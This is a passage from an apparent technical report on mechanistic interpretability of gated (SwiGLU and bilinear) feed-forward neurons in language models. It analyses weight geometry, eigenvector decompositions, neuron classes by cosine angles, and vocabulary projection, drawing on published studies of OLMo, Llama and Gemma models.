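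At c = 1, the gate and up weights are parallel and the neuron has only one reading direction. It has no negative mode, and its activation is approximately N(ĝ·x)² when the gate is open and close to zero when it is shut. This one-sided square is much like squared ReLU, an ungated function that some models use. *Training nGPT* (2026) compares SwiGLU with squared ReLU in models of up to 30 billion parameters. The gap in training loss between them grew with model size but reached only 1%, and SwiGLU was up to 5% slower. A second reading vector may therefore affect performance only modestly, even though it greatly changes how one should interpret a neuron.

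The square also makes large activations grow quickly. *PowLU* (2026), which proposes a replacement for SwiGLU, attributes outliers and unstable training to this quadratic growth. The growth also exaggerates differences between inputs. Doubling the amount of the preferred direction in the input about quadruples the neuron's activation, so an activation four times as large does not mean that the input contains four times as much of a concept.

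### Why the lengths of the weights matter

The gradient argument leads to the sum of the weights as they are, while the eigenvectors are sums of the weights scaled to unit length. The two give the same direction if the gate and up weights have equal lengths. If the lengths differ, the unscaled sum has two problems. The analysis of these problems is original to this report.

One concerns orthogonality. Shabalin and Piotrowski write that the two effective encoders are approximately orthogonal because the gate and up weights are. But the dot product of the encoders is

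$$(w_u+w_g)\cdot(w_u-w_g)=\lVert w_u\rVert^2-\lVert w_g\rVert^2,$$

in which the angle between gate and up does not appear. The encoders are orthogonal exactly when the two weights have the same length. Take perpendicular weights with an up weight of length 1 and a gate weight of length 2. The dot product is 1 − 4 = −3 and both encoders have length √5, so their cosine is −0.6, an angle of about 127 degrees. Conversely, two weights of equal length with a cosine of 0.5 have perfectly orthogonal encoders. The encoders in Gemma 3 may well be close to orthogonal, but that would be evidence of similar lengths.

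The other problem is that the unscaled sum changes under the scaling symmetry between the up and down weights. Multiplying the up weight by 10 and dividing the down weight by 10 leaves the neuron's function the same. But if the gate and up weights were perpendicular and of length 1, their sum moves from midway between them to a direction that has a cosine of 0.995 with the up weight. Its cosine with the true preferred direction drops to 0.77. Two people could therefore analyze models that behave identically and conclude that the same neuron responds to different directions.

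The unit-length version does not change under positive scaling. A negative factor swaps the sum and the difference, up to an overall sign. This is the correct behavior, because a negative factor also swaps positive and negative activations.

With unequal lengths, the condition for the rule also changes. The gradient points along û + ĝ when g/‖w_g‖ equals u/‖w_u‖, so the gate and up values should be similar after each is divided by the length of its own weight. In the example with a gate weight of length 2 and an up weight of length 1, the input of a given length with the highest activation has a gate value twice its up value, and the gradient there is exactly along û + ĝ. The gradient points along the unscaled sum only where g and u are equal, and these inputs are closer in direction to the up weight because it is shorter.

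The error may be small. For perpendicular weights, the unscaled sum has a cosine of 0.95 with the unit-length sum if one weight is twice as long as the other, and 0.89 if it is three times as long. This difference is unlikely to change a neuron's label, though it could push a neuron across a strict threshold in a comparison with transcoder features. Training probably also keeps the lengths from drifting very far apart. Weight decay shrinks all weights, which favours equal lengths wherever one vector can be scaled up and another scaled down without changing the function. Rescaling the up and down weights this way leaves the function exactly the same, but rescaling either of them against the gate weight does so only approximately, when the gate value is large. There is little reason not to divide each weight by its length, since this takes almost no compute and removes both problems.

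### Bilinear layers, where the quadratic form is exact

In ordinary gated layers, g·u approximates the activation only when the gate is open, but in a bilinear layer, which leaves out the gate's nonlinear function, it is the exact activation for every input. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues use this to analyze whole layers from their weights in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* (2024, presented at ICLR 2025).

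Their method starts from an output direction v that someone cares about, such as the direction that raises the score of one word. Neuron i contributes to this direction in proportion to w_d,i·v, so the layer's total output along v is

$$x^{\top}Qx,\qquad Q=\sum_i (w_{d,i}\cdot v)\;w_{g,i}\,w_{u,i}^{\top}.$$

One then makes Q symmetric, which doesn't change the output, and computes its eigenvectors v_j and eigenvalues λ_j. The output becomes a sum of separate terms:

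$$x^{\top}Qx=\sum_j \lambda_j\,(v_j\cdot x)^2$$

A single neuron has only two nonzero eigenvalues, but Q combines thousands of neurons and can have as many as the residual stream has dimensions. The decomposition is useful if a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest. The neuron is no longer the unit of analysis, since one eigenvector can depend on many neurons.

Pearce and colleagues first tried this on small image classifiers. For handwritten digits, only a small fraction of the 512 eigenvalues per digit were large, and the leading eigenvectors looked like strokes of the digit. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. The top eigenvectors of separately trained models of the same size had cosines of 0.8 to 0.9 with each other, so they aren't specific to one training run. However, without noise added to the images during training, the eigenvectors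 picked up stray pixels near the edges.

They also tested the method on a puzzle with a known answer, in which a classifier had to output "true" if an image resembled either a particular picture of a 1 or that picture's negative. The original puzzle used an ordinary network, which the method can't handle, so they trained a bilinear one for the same task. The decomposition found one large eigenvalue, and its eigenvector was the hidden picture. This is an ideal case for the method because squaring gives the same result for a pattern and its negative.

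The language results bear more directly on what a gated neuron computes. In a six-layer model with about 33 million parameters, trained on simple children's stories, one sparse autoencoder feature becomes active on words like "not" and raises the scores of positive words such as "good". Its matrix Q has one large positive eigenvalue, 0.62, and one large negative one, −0.66. This is nearly the pattern of a single neuron with perpendicular gate and up weights, and like that neuron, the feature computes something like a product, in this case of "there is a negation" and "a negative word is likely next". Either condition alone contributes about equally to the positive and negative squared terms, so its contributions cancel, while the two together contribute mainly to the positive term.

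These two eigenvectors predict the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66 when the feature is active, and 0.76 for large activations. The paper describes this example as cherry-picked. A broader test covered features in this model and in two larger ones with 162 and 335 million parameters. A single eigenvector predicted a feature's activation with an average correlation of about 0.65, and two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 for most features.

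The correlations depend heavily on the autoencoder. In one layer, training the autoencoder 16 times as long raised the average from 0.17 to 0.59, although its reconstruction error hardly changed. A low correlation may therefore reflect a poorly trained autoencoder rather than a complicated layer. The method also needs meaningful output directions, and in deeper models these usually come from autoencoders trained on text, so the analysis doesn't rely on the weights alone. An eigenvector also may not represent a single concept, because eigenvectors have to be perpendicular to each other and the concepts that a model uses may not be.

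The cost in performance appears to be small. Pearce and colleagues trained six-layer models of about 30 million parameters on the same stories and compared the losses:

| | Bilinear | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|
| same amount of data | 1.337 | 1.321 |
| same training time | 1.337 | 1.336 |

SwiGLU reached the bilinear model's final loss with 6% less data, but each step took longer, so the advantage almost disappeared at equal training time. Shazeer found a similarly small gap in his larger T5 models. Both comparisons use models far smaller than current ones, and a faster implementation of SwiGLU could restore its advantage at equal training time.

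### What the gate's nonlinearity adds

With a SiLU or GELU gate, the quadratic form describes only part of what a neuron computes. *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Isolated Bias-Free GLU Feed-Forward Blocks by Antipodal Separation* gives an exact split for SiLU, from which it follows that

$$a=\underbrace{\tfrac12\,g\,u}_{\text{same at }x\text{ and }-x}+\underbrace{\tfrac12\,g\tanh\!\big(\tfrac g2\big)\,u}_{\text{opposite at }x\text{ and }-x}.$$

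The first term is exactly half of a bilinear neuron. When g is far from zero, the second is approximately ½|g|u, so the two terms add up to about g·u if g is positive and nearly cancel if it is negative. The first term is the same for an input and its opposite, so only the second term distinguishes them. GELU has the same first term and a second term of similar shape.

*Brain Dump on Parameter Decompositions, Transcoders, etc*, a blog post by guydar, writes the same thing as a product. Since SiLU(g) is g times the sigmoid of g, a SwiGLU activation equals g·u times that sigmoid, which is always between 0 and 1. The sigmoid is 0.95 at a gate value of 3, 0.5 at 0 and 0.05 at −3. The post suggests that the methods for bilinear layers might carry over to SwiGLU under certain conditions, but its proposals are untested.

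The factor makes little difference for a single neuron with an open gate, where it is close to 1, but it is a serious obstacle for a whole layer. The matrix Q sums the neurons' contributions before an input is chosen, while in a SwiGLU layer each contribution has its own factor that depends on the input. Q therefore differs for every token, and its eigenvectors can change from one token to the next.

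The quadratic form can still be a good approximation for particular tokens. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) studied "massive activations", which are extremely large values in a few coordinates of the residual stream on a few tokens. In the Llama 2 7B feed-forward layers that create them, SiLU hardly changes the direction or length of the vector of gate values for these tokens. The researchers therefore replaced SiLU(g) with g and computed a matrix like Q for each output coordinate.

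For each affected coordinate, one eigenvalue was orders of magnitude larger than the rest. The neurons responsible have nearly parallel gate and up weights, so they compute approximately the one-sided square from the case c = 1, or its negative if the weights point in opposite directions. These coordinates also have nearly the same leading eigenvector, which explains why they become large together. This is good evidence that the quadratic form describes something real in a SwiGLU model, but both the neurons and the tokens involved are exceptional.

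Another option is to fit a polynomial to the layer. *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) derives formulas for the best fit to gated layers when the inputs follow a normal distribution, and tests the approach on simple image classifiers. For a single SwiGLU neuron whose gate value g and up value u are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the best quadratic fit is ½g·u + 0.21u. At g = u = 3, this gives 5.1, while the true activation is 8.6. A fit to typical inputs can therefore be far off for the strong activations that people usually want to interpret.

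Fine-tuning can also remove the nonlinearity. Pearce and colleagues did this with TinyLlama-1.1B by replacing SiLU with z·sigmoid(βz), which equals SiLU at β = 1 and the linear function z/2 at β = 0. They lowered β from 1 to 0 over 120 million tokens and trained for another 280 million. The loss ended about 0.05 above that of a control model that kept its SiLU, and the gap was still shrinking. They tried only one schedule, so a better one might increase the loss less. But fine-tuning also changes the weights, so the converted model's eigenvectors may not show how the original worked.

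Near the gate's switching point, no single direction describes a neuron. At a gate value of 0, σ(g) is zero and the gradient is ½u·w_g, so a small change to the input affects the output only through the gate weight. At −1.28, where SiLU has its minimum, the slope is zero and the gradient is −0.28·w_u, so only the up weight matters. Between these two points, the gradient shifts from one weight to the other. We therefore have to interpret the gate and up weights separately for weak activations, including the weakly negative gate values that Gerstner and Schütze found to matter in some neurons.

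## Measuring the angles between gate, up and down weights

The effective encoders describe which inputs a neuron responds to. Its effect on the residual stream then depends on the direction of its down weight relative to its gate and up weights. The cosines of the three pairwise angles between these vectors show whether the neuron writes along a direction that it reads, against it, or in an unrelated direction. Gerstner and Schütze computed all of these cosines in less than a minute per model on a single GPU. The vectors in a model file need some preparation before the cosines are computed, because the model rescales the stream after one layer writes to it and before the next layer reads from it.

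### Putting the three weights in the same space

The down weight writes to the residual stream itself, while the gate and up weights read a normalised copy of it. Most current models use RMSNorm for this step. It brings the stream vector s to a fixed length and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned scale γ:

$$x=\gamma\odot\hat s,\qquad \hat s=\sqrt d\,\frac{s}{\lVert s\rVert}$$

The up value is therefore w_u·x = (γ⊙w_u)·ŝ, so it depends on the stream through γ⊙w_u rather than w_u. The same holds for the gate weight. Researchers call this "folding" the scale into the weights, and it can change the cosine between two weights. For example, an up weight of (3, 1) and a down weight of (1, 3) have a cosine of 0.6. If γ is (3, 1), the folded up weight is (9, 1) and the cosine drops to 0.42.

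The folded weights are also the right ones to use for the effective encoders, because the quadratic form's preferred directions are the best among inputs of a given length, and ŝ always has length √d.

LayerNorm also subtracts the average of the coordinates, so for models that use it, one should subtract from each folded reading vector the average of its own entries. Gerstner and Schütze leave the learned scale out of their description for simplicity and note that OLMo has none. *Closed Gates Leak* (Dam and Gopalakrishnan, 2026) includes it.

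Gemma 2 and Gemma 3 normalise the feed-forward layer's output as well, before adding it to the stream. With m for the layer's raw output and γ′ for the scale of this extra step, the layer adds

$$\gamma'\odot\sqrt d\,\frac{m}{\lVert m\rVert}=\frac{\sqrt d}{\lVert m\rVert}\sum_i a_i\,(\gamma'\odot w_{d,i}).$$

Each neuron writes along γ′⊙w_d, so this vector should replace w_d in the cosines. The public code for both models stores each scale minus 1, so the actual scale is the stored value plus 1. The factor in front of the sum is positive and the same for every neuron, so it doesn't change any angle. But it varies by token: when other neurons are very active, m is longer and a given activation moves the stream less. The cosines don't measure this effect. Dam and Gopalakrishnan left Gemma 2 and OLMo 2 out of their analysis because both normalise this output.

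### What chance would produce

The cosine between two independent random directions in d dimensions has mean 0 and standard deviation 1/√d. The standard deviation is 0.020 in Gemma 3 4B (d = 2,560) and 0.016 in OLMo-7B (d = 4,096). OLMo-7B has 352,256 neurons, which give about a million cosines. If these were random, the largest would be around 0.08. An angle of 78 degrees, which has a cosine of 0.2, is well outside this range.

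This baseline can be too low for the angle between gate and up, because folding multiplies both vectors by the same γ. If the raw weights are random, the standard deviation after folding is

$$\frac{\sqrt{\sum_j\gamma_j^4}}{\sum_j\gamma_j^2},$$

which equals 1/√d only if all the scales have the same size. Suppose that 1% of the coordinates have a scale of 10 and the rest have a scale of 1. At d = 2,560, the standard deviation rises from 0.02 to 0.10, because a few coordinates dominate both vectors. Trained weights may also share directions for other reasons, such as the average input that sets the gates' thresholds. A safer baseline comes from the model itself: pair each neuron's up weight with the gate or down weight of some other neuron in the same layer, and see how widely those cosines spread.

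### Which signs carry information

Flipping the signs of both the up and down weights leaves a neuron's function unchanged. This flip preserves the cosine between up and down but reverses the sign of the gate's cosine with each of them, so only the up-down cosine has a sign that is meaningful on its own. Whether the other two cosines agree in sign is also meaningful, because they reverse together. A convenient convention is to flip up and down wherever the cosine between gate and up is negative.

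This can make two descriptions of the same neuron appear to conflict. In their 2025 paper, Gerstner and Schütze report that neuron 31.9634 of OLMo-7B has a gate–up cosine of −0.72 and a strongest activation of +5.12. In *GLUScope*, they describe the same neuron's gate and up weights as highly similar and record its strongest activation as −5.12. Flipping the signs of the up and down weights accounts for both differences, so the two descriptions agree.

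### The six classes

Gerstner and Schütze sort neurons into six classes by the sign and size of the cosine between up and down, and by the size of the cosine between gate and down. They treat a cosine as zero unless its magnitude exceeds 0.5. The examples assume that the gate is open and that the weights stand for simple concepts, such as "the next word is *review*" or "the next word is a verb".

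| Class | cos(up, down) | Size of cos(gate, down) | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| enrichment | above 0.5 | above 0.5 | All three weights stand for *review*. The neuron makes *review* more likely where it is already likely. |
| conditional enrichment | above 0.5 | below 0.5 | The gate reads "verb", up and down stand for *review*. If a verb is likely, the neuron strengthens any evidence for or against *review*. |
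| depletion | below −0.5 | above 0.5 | Gate and up read *review*, down is its opposite. The neuron makes *review* less likely where it was likely. |
| conditional depletion | below −0.5 | below 0.5 | The gate reads "verb", up reads *review*, down is its opposite. If a verb is likely, the neuron weakens any evidence for or against *review*. |
| proportional change | between | above 0.5 | Gate and down stand for *review*, up reads "verb". If *review* is likely, the neuron raises it where a verb fits and lowers it where one doesn't. |
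| orthogonal output | between | below 0.5 | The gate reads "verb", up reads "this is a recipe", down promotes *stir*. |

Gerstner and Schütze call neurons in every class except orthogonal output "input manipulators", since they write along a direction that they read.

The classification does not use the angle between gate and up. If the other two cosines are close to 1, 0 or −1, they determine this angle, but otherwise they leave it partly open. With b for the cosine between up and down and c for the one between gate and down,

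$$bc-\sqrt{(1-b^2)(1-c^2)}\;\le\;\cos(w_g,w_u)\;\le\;bc+\sqrt{(1-b^2)(1-c^2)}.$$

If the down weight's cosines with the gate and up weights are both 0.9, the gate–up cosine must be between 0.62 and 1. If both are 0.5, it can be anything from −0.5 to 1. Gerstner and Schütze label a neuron "atypical" if its gate–up angle doesn't match the pure form of its class. For example, if the gate and up weights are perpendicular and the down weight lies halfway between them, its cosine with each is 0.71. The neuron counts as atypical enrichment, even though its weights are far from collinear.

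The 0.5 threshold is permissive, as Gerstner and Schütze acknowledge. The squared cosine is the share of the down weight's squared length that lies along the up weight. At the threshold this share is only a quarter, so the neuron writes mostly in directions orthogonal to the up weight. A neuron with a cosine of 0.4, meanwhile, is classed as orthogonal output even though its cosine is more than 20 times the chance level. The classes are useful for summarising a layer, but the three cosines are more informative about a single neuron.

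### What the weights of twelve models look like

In all twelve models that Gerstner and Schütze studied, the cosines between gate and up weights cluster around zero, in line with what Shabalin and Piotrowski reported. Most neurons therefore read two different directions.

In every model, the median cosine between the up and down weights is positive in the early layers, peaks in the early-middle layers and is negative in the final layers. In Llama-3.2-3B, which is typical, a quarter of the neurons are input manipulators, and the share reaches half in layers 7 to 11. More than 80% of these input manipulators belong to the conditional enrichment class. The late layers have fewer input manipulators, and these are often proportional change or depletion neurons.

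For OLMo-7B, Gerstner and Schütze published full counts:

| Class | Neurons | Share | Of these, atypical |
|---|---|---|---|
| orthogonal output | 192,377 | 54.6% | not defined |
| conditional enrichment | 122,347 | 34.7% | 674 |
| proportional change | 23,942 | 6.8% | 128 |
| conditional depletion | 12,483 | 3.5% | 44 |
| depletion | 847 | 0.2% | 604 |
| enrichment | 260 | 0.1% | 236 |

The pure unconditional cases are rare. Only 267 neurons, fewer than one in a thousand, are typical enrichment or depletion neurons with gate, up and down weights roughly along one line. Of the 159,879 input manipulators, 1,113 (0.7%) have a gate–up cosine above 0.5 in magnitude.

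The models differ in detail, most of all in the first layer. In Yi-6B, 68% of first-layer neurons are conditional enrichment neurons. That share then falls to almost zero before rising again to about 25% in layers 11 to 17. In OLMo-1B, conditional depletion neurons make up 17% of one of the middle layers.

Plots of individual neurons also show that the class boundaries do not follow natural gaps in the data. No cluster of neurons has all cosines near zero, although the name "orthogonal output" might suggest one. Many orthogonal output neurons belong to the same clusters as the enrichment and depletion neurons but fall short of the threshold. The clusters also do not reach a cosine of 1. Gerstner and Schütze conclude that input manipulators add related information instead of just amplifying what they read, as in a neuron that reads "Ireland" and writes "Dublin".

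These patterns may be specific to gated models. Gerstner and Schütze cite earlier work that found depletion-like neurons mostly in the early layers of GPT-2, the opposite of their own result. Dam and Gopalakrishnan report a median cosine between reading and writing weights of −0.10 for GPT-2 and −0.36 for Pythia-160m, both ungated models.

### From angles to effects

Gerstner and Schütze suggest that conditional enrichment neurons build up information about the concepts in a text, such as facts related to a name, while depletion neurons in late layers remove information that no longer helps predict the next word. This fits the order in which the classes appear, but it remains a hypothesis because their 2025 paper contains no ablations (experiments that switch neurons off to see what changes).

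In a 2026 follow-up, *Weakening neurons*, Gerstner and three colleagues call neurons "strengthening" or "weakening" instead of enriching or depleting. According to Dam and Gopalakrishnan, the paper found that weakening neurons have a strong effect when their gate values are negative.

SiLU and GELU dip slightly below zero, so when the gate is shut, an enrichment neuron subtracts a little of the direction it adds when the gate is open. The class names therefore apply only when the gate is open. Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that 62 to 83% of gates are shut at a typical token in the ten gated models they examined. In OLMo-7B, Gerstner and Schütze found a strong negative correlation between a neuron's up–down cosine and how often its gate is open, so the neurons that look most like enrichment neurons tend to be the ones that subtract most often.

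One such neuron has little effect, but the effects of thousands add up. Dam and Gopalakrishnan classify a neuron as strengthening if the dot product of its folded up weight and its down weight is positive, however small. By this standard, 53 to 91% of neurons in the middle layers are strengthening. To measure their joint effect, Dam and Gopalakrishnan removed the previous layer's contribution from a feed-forward layer's input and compared what the layer wrote along the direction of that contribution with and without it. In all ten models, the layer wrote less along this direction when the contribution was present, and strengthening neurons with shut gates accounted for most or all of this damping.

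The damping isn't specific to particular content, since the same layer's contribution at a different token was damped slightly more than the token's own. The next gated layer damps an average direction by 15 to 46%, although it amplifies between a fifth and a third of individual directions.

An intervention supports this explanation. Dam and Gopalakrishnan continued to train Qwen2.5-0.5B while gradually setting the negative part of the gate's function to zero. The damping fell from 0.34 of the previous contribution's length to zero, while in a control run with an unchanged gate it was still 0.32. Three runs with different data orders gave closely matching results. The altered model's loss was 0.165 higher than the control's, so a model trained with the negative part performs worse without it.

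A layer full of enrichment neurons can therefore shrink most of what it reads. Such neurons could still build up concepts, since a few open gates could strongly amplify the right directions while many shut ones weakly reduce everything else. But to conclude that a layer enriches the stream, one needs to know which gates are open as well as the layer's median cosine.

### Double checking

Although gate and up weights are nearly orthogonal, they don't always represent unrelated concepts. Gerstner and Schütze found neurons whose gate and up weights both point towards the same concept, despite being quite different from each other. They call this "double checking".

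Two perpendicular vectors can both be fairly close in direction to a third. For example, (1, 0) and (0, 1) are perpendicular, and each has a cosine of 1/√2 ≈ 0.71 with (1, 1). No direction can have a higher cosine with both, because its squared cosines with two perpendicular vectors add up to at most 1. In general, if gate and up have a cosine of c, the direction midway between them has a cosine of √((1+c)/2) with each. This direction is also the neuron's effective encoder for positive activations.

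Double checking makes a neuron more selective. If gate and up are the same vector, the neuron activates strongly for inputs throughout the half-space on that vector's side. If they are perpendicular, both values are positive only in a quadrant, half that size. The activation also falls off faster as the input turns away from the preferred direction. The table shows the activation as a share of its peak for fixed-length inputs as they turn towards the gate weight, using the approximation a ≈ g·u.

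| Angle from the preferred direction | Gate and up parallel | Gate and up perpendicular |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 1 |
| 30° | 0.75 | 0.5 |
| 45° | 0.5 | 0 |
| 60° | 0.25 | −0.5 |

At 60 degrees, the perpendicular neuron has a negative activation. It still responds strongly across a half-space, because the gate alone decides whether the neuron is on. The up weight divides that half-space into a positive and a negative half. Double checking therefore prevents false positives but produces negative activations, which subtract the down weight. This is harmless only if such inputs are rare or if subtracting the down weight is useful for them.

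Perpendicular weights may have another advantage. If gate and up values are normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the average activation is exactly c/2 for both SiLU and GELU. A neuron with parallel weights (c = 1) then adds half of its down weight on average, even for irrelevant inputs, while the contributions of a neuron with perpendicular weights (c = 0) average to zero.

Gerstner and Schütze propose that gate and up weights are so often nearly orthogonal because double checking is useful. The geometry shows that double checking could be useful, but there is little evidence that it is common. Independent random vectors are nearly orthogonal anyway, so a cosine near zero can't distinguish double checking from a neuron that combines two unrelated concepts. Gerstner and Schütze took their examples from the last layers of one model and chose neurons that were likely to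 be interpretable. Two of the three main case studies they label as double checking have gate–up cosines of 0.48 and 0.50, about 30 times the chance level, so these neurons don't illustrate the orthogonal case well.

A better test would find a direction that represents the concept independently, such as a word's unembedding vector, and check that the gate and up weights each have a cosine with it far above chance. The down weight can serve as this direction only for neurons that write the concept they read. In OLMo-7B, the 840 atypical enrichment and depletion neurons (0.24% of the model's neurons) fit this description. Their gate and up weights both align with the down weight but not with each other.

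### How the gate–up angle arises in training

Gate and up weights start out as independent random vectors, so they are nearly orthogonal before training, and only alignment between them has to be learned. The typical cosine between up and down weights in a trained model, by contrast, is far from its random starting value. Dam and Gopalakrishnan followed several gated models through training checkpoints and found that the alignment between reading and writing weights grew along with the damping. In OLMo-1B, the damping rose from 0.004 after 2 billion tokens to 0.304 after 3 trillion.

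There is a reason to expect some gate and up weights to align as well. Weight decay pulls every weight towards zero with a strength λ, so at the end of training the benefit of each weight must balance this pull. Let δ be the derivative of the loss with respect to the neuron's activation on a given token. The balance requires

$$\lambda w_u=-\mathbb E[\delta\,\sigma(g)\,x],\qquad \lambda w_g=-\mathbb E[\delta\,\sigma'(g)\,u\,x].$$

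If gate values are large in magnitude, σ(g) is close to g and σ′(g) to 1 on tokens where the gate is open, and both are close to zero elsewhere. With M for the symmetric matrix −E[δxxᵀ], where only tokens with an open gate contribute, the two conditions become λw_u = Mw_g and λw_g = Mw_u. Adding and subtracting them gives

$$M(w_u+w_g)=\lambda(w_u+w_g),\qquad M(w_u-w_g)=-\lambda(w_u-w_g).$$

The sum and the difference of the weights must therefore each be either zero or an eigenvector of M with the right eigenvalue. If only the positive mode helps the model predict text, nothing balances the decay of the difference, so the difference shrinks to zero and gate and up become identical. If only the negative mode helps, they become negatives of each other. If both modes help, the sum and difference are perpendicular, which means that gate and up have equal lengths but can have any angle between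 them.

This would explain why most pairs stay apart, given that typical neurons use both modes about equally often. But it assumes that training has converged and that gate values are large, and neither is quite true of real models. The way common optimisers apply weight decay also doesn't lead to exactly these equations. The equal lengths apply to the raw weights, before folding.

Engineers found the issue while trying to train models with 8-bit numbers (FP8), which save memory and time but cover a narrow range. A single very large activation can exceed that range or leave too little precision for the rest. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* (2025) summarises earlier findings that SwiGLU amplifies such outliers and that a rescaled variant, Smooth-SwiGLU, stabilised FP8 runs that had diverged. Fishman and colleagues, who proposed this variant, reportedly traced the outliers to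 neurons whose gate and up weights align over long training runs.

Evidence from finished models is consistent with this. The neurons that Sun and colleagues identified as the source of massive activations in Llama 2 7B have nearly parallel gate and up weights. But alignment can't be the whole cause, because going from perpendicular to parallel weights only doubles the largest possible activation if the lengths of the weights and the input stay the same. Activations orders of magnitude above normal also require long weight vectors or inputs that point almost exactly in the preferred direction. *Towards Fully FP8 GEMM LLM Training at Scale* also cites findings that gated layers in general and the normalisation before each layer contribute to outliers. *Elucidating the Design Space of FP4 training* (2025) tested Smooth-SwiGLU in Llama models with 4-bit training and found that the gap to 16-bit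 training still grew with model size.

A small informal experiment tracked the angle between two reading weights directly, though in a different kind of layer. The experimenters took a 124-million-parameter language model with squared-ReLU neurons, which compute ReLU(w·x)², and gave each neuron two separate reading vectors, so that it computed ReLU(w_a·x)·ReLU(w_b·x). When the vectors started nearly orthogonal, the cosine similarity between the two reading matrices rose to about 0.77 within 1,750 steps. When the similarity started at 0.999, it fell, but the two runs did not reach a common value in the time available.

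These runs are weak evidence about gated models. They were short, the learning rate and other settings had been tuned for the original layer, and the version that reached 0.77 had 1.5 times as many feed-forward weights as the original. More importantly, a product of two ReLUs is never negative, so these neurons have no negative mode. By the argument from weight decay, neurons that work at only one sign are the ones whose reading weights should align. The rise to 0.77 fits that prediction, but a proper test would track the gate and up weights across the public checkpoints of a SwiGLU model and check whether the pairs that align belong to neurons that rarely take one of the two signs.

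## Naming what a neuron detects and testing the name on text

The angles between a neuron's weights show how it changes the stream, but not which concept it responds to. An enrichment neuron that strengthens predictions of "review" might have the same three cosines as one that strengthens predictions of closing brackets. To find a name, researchers compare the neuron's weight vectors with the model's token vectors, then test the name on text.

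### Vocabulary projection

The unembedding matrix contains one vector U_t for each token t. The model scores a token by taking the dot product of this vector with the final, normalised stream. Vocabulary projection does the same with a weight vector w in place of the stream:

$$z_t = w\cdot U_t$$

One then sorts the vocabulary by z_t and looks at the tokens at the top and bottom of the list. Gerstner and Schütze use the cosine between w and U_t instead of the dot product, so that the length of a token's vector doesn't affect its rank.

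For the down weight, z_t measures the neuron's effect on the score of token t per unit of activation. An activation of 5 changes the score by 5z_t, ignoring the final normalisation and anything later layers do. A negative activation reverses the sign of each effect, so the neuron promotes the tokens at the bottom of the list.

For the gate and up weights, z_t measures how much two readings of the stream overlap. If the up weight has a cosine of 0.6 with the vector for "review", the up value tends to be high when the stream already gives "review" a high score as the next token, whether or not the word has appeared in the text so far. For inputs with no preferred direction, the correlation between the up value and that score is exactly 0.6.

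Projection is linear, so the token list for an effective encoder comes from adding or subtracting the scores of the unit-length gate and up weights. The sum describes positive activations, and the difference describes negative ones. A token that scores high on both weights stays high in the sum, but its scores cancel in the difference.

In early layers, the stream resembles the embedding of the current token more than a prediction of the next one, so Gerstner and Schütze also compared weights with the input embeddings. For neuron 4.5772 of OLMo-7B (neuron 5772 of layer 4, counting from zero), comparison with the unembedding suggests that it predicts "ian", as in "Egyptian". When the weights are compared with the input embeddings, "Egypt" appears in the lists for all three, and the neuron activates on "Egypt".

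Every vector has a top-20 list, even a random one, and forms such as "review" and "Review" have similar vectors, so a list can look coherent by accident. A better sign is that a few tokens score far above the rest. Kurtosis measures this:

$$\mathrm{Kurt}(z)=\mathbb E\!\left[\left(\frac{z-\mu}{s}\right)^4\right]-3$$

Here μ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the scores over the vocabulary. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 0. *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) uses high kurtosis of the output weight's projection to find neurons that promote or suppress a specific set of tokens. In ungated models, skewness, which measures whether the extreme scores are mostly high or mostly low, distinguishes promoting neurons from suppressing ones. Skewness alone can't distinguish them in a gated model, because the activation can take either sign.

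Gerstner and Schütze set their threshold at a kurtosis of about 231. A neuron would reach roughly this value if ten tokens out of 50,000 scored 37 times the typical spread of the others. About 0.5% of OLMo-7B's neurons pass (1,729 of 352,256), and most are in the final layers. The main case studies all come from this group. For five of the six classes, Gerstner and Schütze picked the neuron with the highest kurtosis, so the neurons they studied are close to the most readable in the model.

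### Two neurons with clear names

Neuron 28.4737 is an enrichment neuron. Its down weight projects to "review" and "Review", and its gate and up weights are similar enough to the down weight that the same tokens describe them. If the stream already promotes "review", the neuron should therefore activate positively and promote it further. Its strongest activation in about 20 million tokens of OLMo's training data is 13.75, on the line break after an e-book's description, where the next word is "Reviews".

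Neuron 28.9766 does the same for "well". Its gate, up and down weights all project to "well", and the gate weight's lowest-scoring tokens include "far" and "high". The neuron's strongest activation, 18.63, is on "Oh" in a passage that continues ", well". Gerstner and Schütze class the neuron as conditional enrichment, but because its gate weight also projects to "well", it works much like the "review" neuron.

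Both names describe only positive activations. The inputs that should make the "well" neuron most negative lie along its gate weight minus its up weight, and the "well" component largely cancels in that difference. The neuron's strongest negative activation is −3.66, on "more" before "fully", and no obvious name fits it.

The gate–up cosine also predicts which sign should be stronger. With an open gate and inputs of a fixed length, the largest positive activation is (1 + c)/(1 − c) times the largest negative one, where c is this cosine. Gerstner and Schütze don't make this comparison, but their published values allow it for all six main case studies:

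| Neuron | Main token | Gate–up cosine | Predicted ratio | Strongest activations | Actual ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 28.4737 | review | 0.53 | 3.2 | 13.75 and −2.25 | 6.1 |
| 28.9766 | well | 0.48 | 2.8 | 18.63 and −3.66 | 5.1 |
| 29.10900 | these | 0.50 | 3.0 | 12.79 and −2.18 | 5.9 |
| 30.10972 | when | −0.45 | 0.38 | 2.67 and −6.14 | 0.43 |
| 29.4180 | there | −0.03 | 0.95 | 14.41 and −2.31 | 6.2 |
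| 31.9634 | again | −0.72 | 0.17 | 5.12 and −3.48 | 1.5 |

The predicted sign is correct for the first four neurons. The prediction fails for the "there" neuron, whose gate and up weights are almost perpendicular. Both project to "here", and the strongest activation is on "or" in "here or there". The geometry allows equally strong activations of both signs, but text evidently contains many inputs that align with both weight vectors and few that align strongly with only the gate. The prediction is further off for the "again" neuron, whose negative activations should be about six times as strong as its positive ones but are weaker.

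### Neuron 31.9634 and its signs

Flipping the signs of the up and down weights reconciles the 2025 paper's description of the "again" neuron with the one that Gerstner and Schütze give in *GLUScope*. The two agree in every detail after such a flip:

| | 2025 paper | After flipping up and down | *GLUScope* |
|---|---|---|---|
| gate weight | minus "again" | minus "again" | minus "again" |
| up weight | "again" | minus "again" | minus "again" |
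| down weight | minus "again" | "again" | "again" |
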